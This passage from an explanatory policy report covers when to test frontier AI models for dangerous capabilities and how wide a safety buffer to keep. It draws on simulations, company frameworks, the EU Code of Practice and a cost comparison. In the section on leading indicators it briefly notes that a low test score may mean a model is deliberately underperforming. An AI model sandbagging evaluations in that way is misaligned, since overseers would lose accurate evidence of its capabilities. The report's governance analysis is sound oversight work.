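The opposite allocation, with nearly all the testing effort above level 6, also works badly. Testers couldn't see models approaching the threshold, and the average delay grew by about one step. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. They also simulated competition between companies that quickly reduces spending on new tests. In that case, the early tests keep the estimates accurate until models outgrow them, and then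 the estimates fall far behind. A forecaster who saw only the test results might mistake this lag for a slowdown in dangerous capabilities.

The numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say that their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. They looked at published evaluations by Apollo Research and METR but couldn't work out detection rates from them. The study is therefore useful for comparing ways to spend a testing budget, but developers can't use it to estimate how many months of delay to expect. A buffer has to cover both any such delay and the time needed to build safeguards.

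### What company frameworks provide for

OpenAI's 2025 framework is fairly close to the preparation rule, because it commits the company to starting work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold. Its indicative thresholds also work as alert levels. But if "likely" means a probability above 50%, OpenAI would start too late whenever early action costs less than half of the loss it avoids. In the hypothetical example, the right probability for starting was 10%.

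Anthropic's earlier rule built in a margin by allowing lighter safeguards only for models "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. But it set no fixed distance, so outsiders couldn't calculate the size of the margin.

Early frameworks called for a new round of tests after a set increase in training compute. That made sense when larger training runs were the main source of progress. This rule is less reliable now that later rounds of training, better scaffolds and more inference compute can also make a model much more capable.

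The Frontier Model Forum describes a broader set of triggers. Some developers skip the full assessment for models trained with less than a certain amount of compute, unless those models have specialised abilities, for example from training mainly on biological sequences. Research and assessment teams also consider planned design improvements and whether a model will be a major launch when they choose which larger models to test.

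During training, developers can run quick tests as leading indicators and check whether the results depart from the pattern of earlier models. A sudden rise and an unexpectedly low score are both reasons to test further, since a low score may mean that the test is broken or that the model is underperforming on purpose. A few developers have begun to track these indicators on live dashboards, though the Forum says this isn't yet established practice.

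The right time to test also depends on the hazard. Misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only after wide release, so developers can test for it shortly before then. A model that might act dangerously on its own, or that a sophisticated attacker might steal, could already be a threat during training. Some developers avoid part of the forecasting problem by putting safeguards in place that are strong enough for any plausible test result, then completing the tests during a limited release.

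Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But they found that companies' written commitments were weak on risk analysis and evaluation, the category that includes setting thresholds. A company that adopted the best commitment on each point from across the twelve frameworks would score only 39% in that category, compared with 75% for governance.

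They also found that companies tend to promise to develop safeguards instead of specifying them in advance. This makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a company is starting early enough, because nobody can estimate how long unspecified safeguards will take to build.

### What the European Code requires

The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that sign it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached. For each risk with such tiers, they must estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. They can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. They may draw on surveys, combined forecasts and estimates made jointly with other companies.

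Several other duties affect how early a developer has to act:

- Developers must run lighter tests at trigger points throughout a model's life. They can define these points by time, training compute, inference compute, stage of development or how many people have access.
- When they judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin. It has to allow for improvements after the test, weak elicitation, the failure of safeguards and the past accuracy of similar assessments.
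- If they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, they must act before proceeding. They can't wait until it has become unacceptable.
- They must review the whole framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and consider how they expect to develop and use models over the following 12.

The lighter tests are important because an ability that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year, which is far too fast for an annual review alone. The duty to consider past accuracy also helps, since a company whose earlier assessments were too low would have to account for that when setting its next margin. But the Code doesn't specify how wide a margin should be, only that it must be "appropriate for the systemic risk".

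For both its hacking tier and its chemical and biological tier, METR's template requires protection against theft by most malicious attackers before the company *develops* a model that reaches the tier. The company can test the finished model only after that deadline has passed, so it can follow the rule only if it correctly forecasts when a model will reach the tier.

Developers must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, including these estimates, within five business days of confirming it. It isn't clear that any company has published its estimates. OpenAI's public warnings use phrases such as "in the near future", which give neither a range of dates nor a probability. Without published estimates, outsiders can't check how well companies predict their own models.

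A combined forecast might be easier to publish. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* describes a meeting of the European Commission's taskforce for companies that have signed the Code, where participants considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. This could hide any one company's plans while giving governments a date to prepare for. But like any panel forecast, it would keep the errors that all the companies share, and a developer well ahead of its competitors could reach a tier long before the forecast date.

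### Do wide buffers block useful models?

The main objection to a wide buffer is that it restricts models on weak evidence. Safeguards can slow a model down and block legitimate requests from biologists and security researchers, even if the danger never appears. A model can do very well on biology tests without giving much practical help. The laboratory trial of 2025, for example, found no significant benefit to novices.

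For a rough estimate, suppose the developer in the earlier example has to choose between a narrow buffer, which suits a doubling time of eight months, and a wide one, which suits four months. As before, each month of earlier preparation costs $2 million and each month of delay costs $20 million.

| | Ability doubles every 8 months | Ability doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow buffer, start at 4.8 hours | Ready on time | 3 months late, costing $60 million |
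| Wide buffer, start at 2.8 hours | 6 months early, costing $12 million | Ready on time, but $6 million for starting 3 months sooner |

The wide buffer has the lower expected cost if the chance of the fast trend is above about 18%. If a month of unnecessary safeguards cost $10 million instead of $2 million, that threshold would rise to about 67%. So critics of wide buffers may be right when safeguards are expensive for legitimate users and the fast trend is unlikely.

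The strongest reply concerns models whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. A company that runs a model on its own servers can add a filter later, restrict access or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to copies on other people's computers, and users can remove safeguards through further training. A three-month delay then leaves the model permanently unprotected, which makes the loss much larger and justifies preparing at a much lower probability. METR's template rules out releasing the weights of any model in its chemical and biological tier. Theft creates the same problem, which is why the template requires security so early.

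This reply justifies a wide buffer before releasing weights, but not for every model that a company keeps on its own servers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that a developer may be able to learn from a limited release of a hosted model and still change course. But that works mainly for harms that grow gradually. It may be reasonable for some kinds of hacking, where early misuse could serve as a warning, but it would be reckless for a weapon that could cause a pandemic on first use.

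The case for withholding weights is also weaker if people can already download an equally capable model. The Code partly reflects this by exempting a model from its security commitments if anyone can download a more capable one. A wide buffer therefore matters most for the first company considering releasing weights at a new level of capability.

Much of the disagreement disappears if developers separate building safeguards from switching them on. A developer could begin engineering work and security improvements at a low alert level, then restrict users only at a higher one. Legitimate users would lose nothing until then, and the company would risk only doing work it might not need. The Code says that safeguards should ideally be precise, for example by reducing biological risks without unduly limiting medical research, but it acknowledges that precise methods take more technical effort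 than blunt ones. People who worry about blocking useful models therefore also have a reason to want developers to start early, because a developer that runs out of time will probably have to use blunt safeguards.
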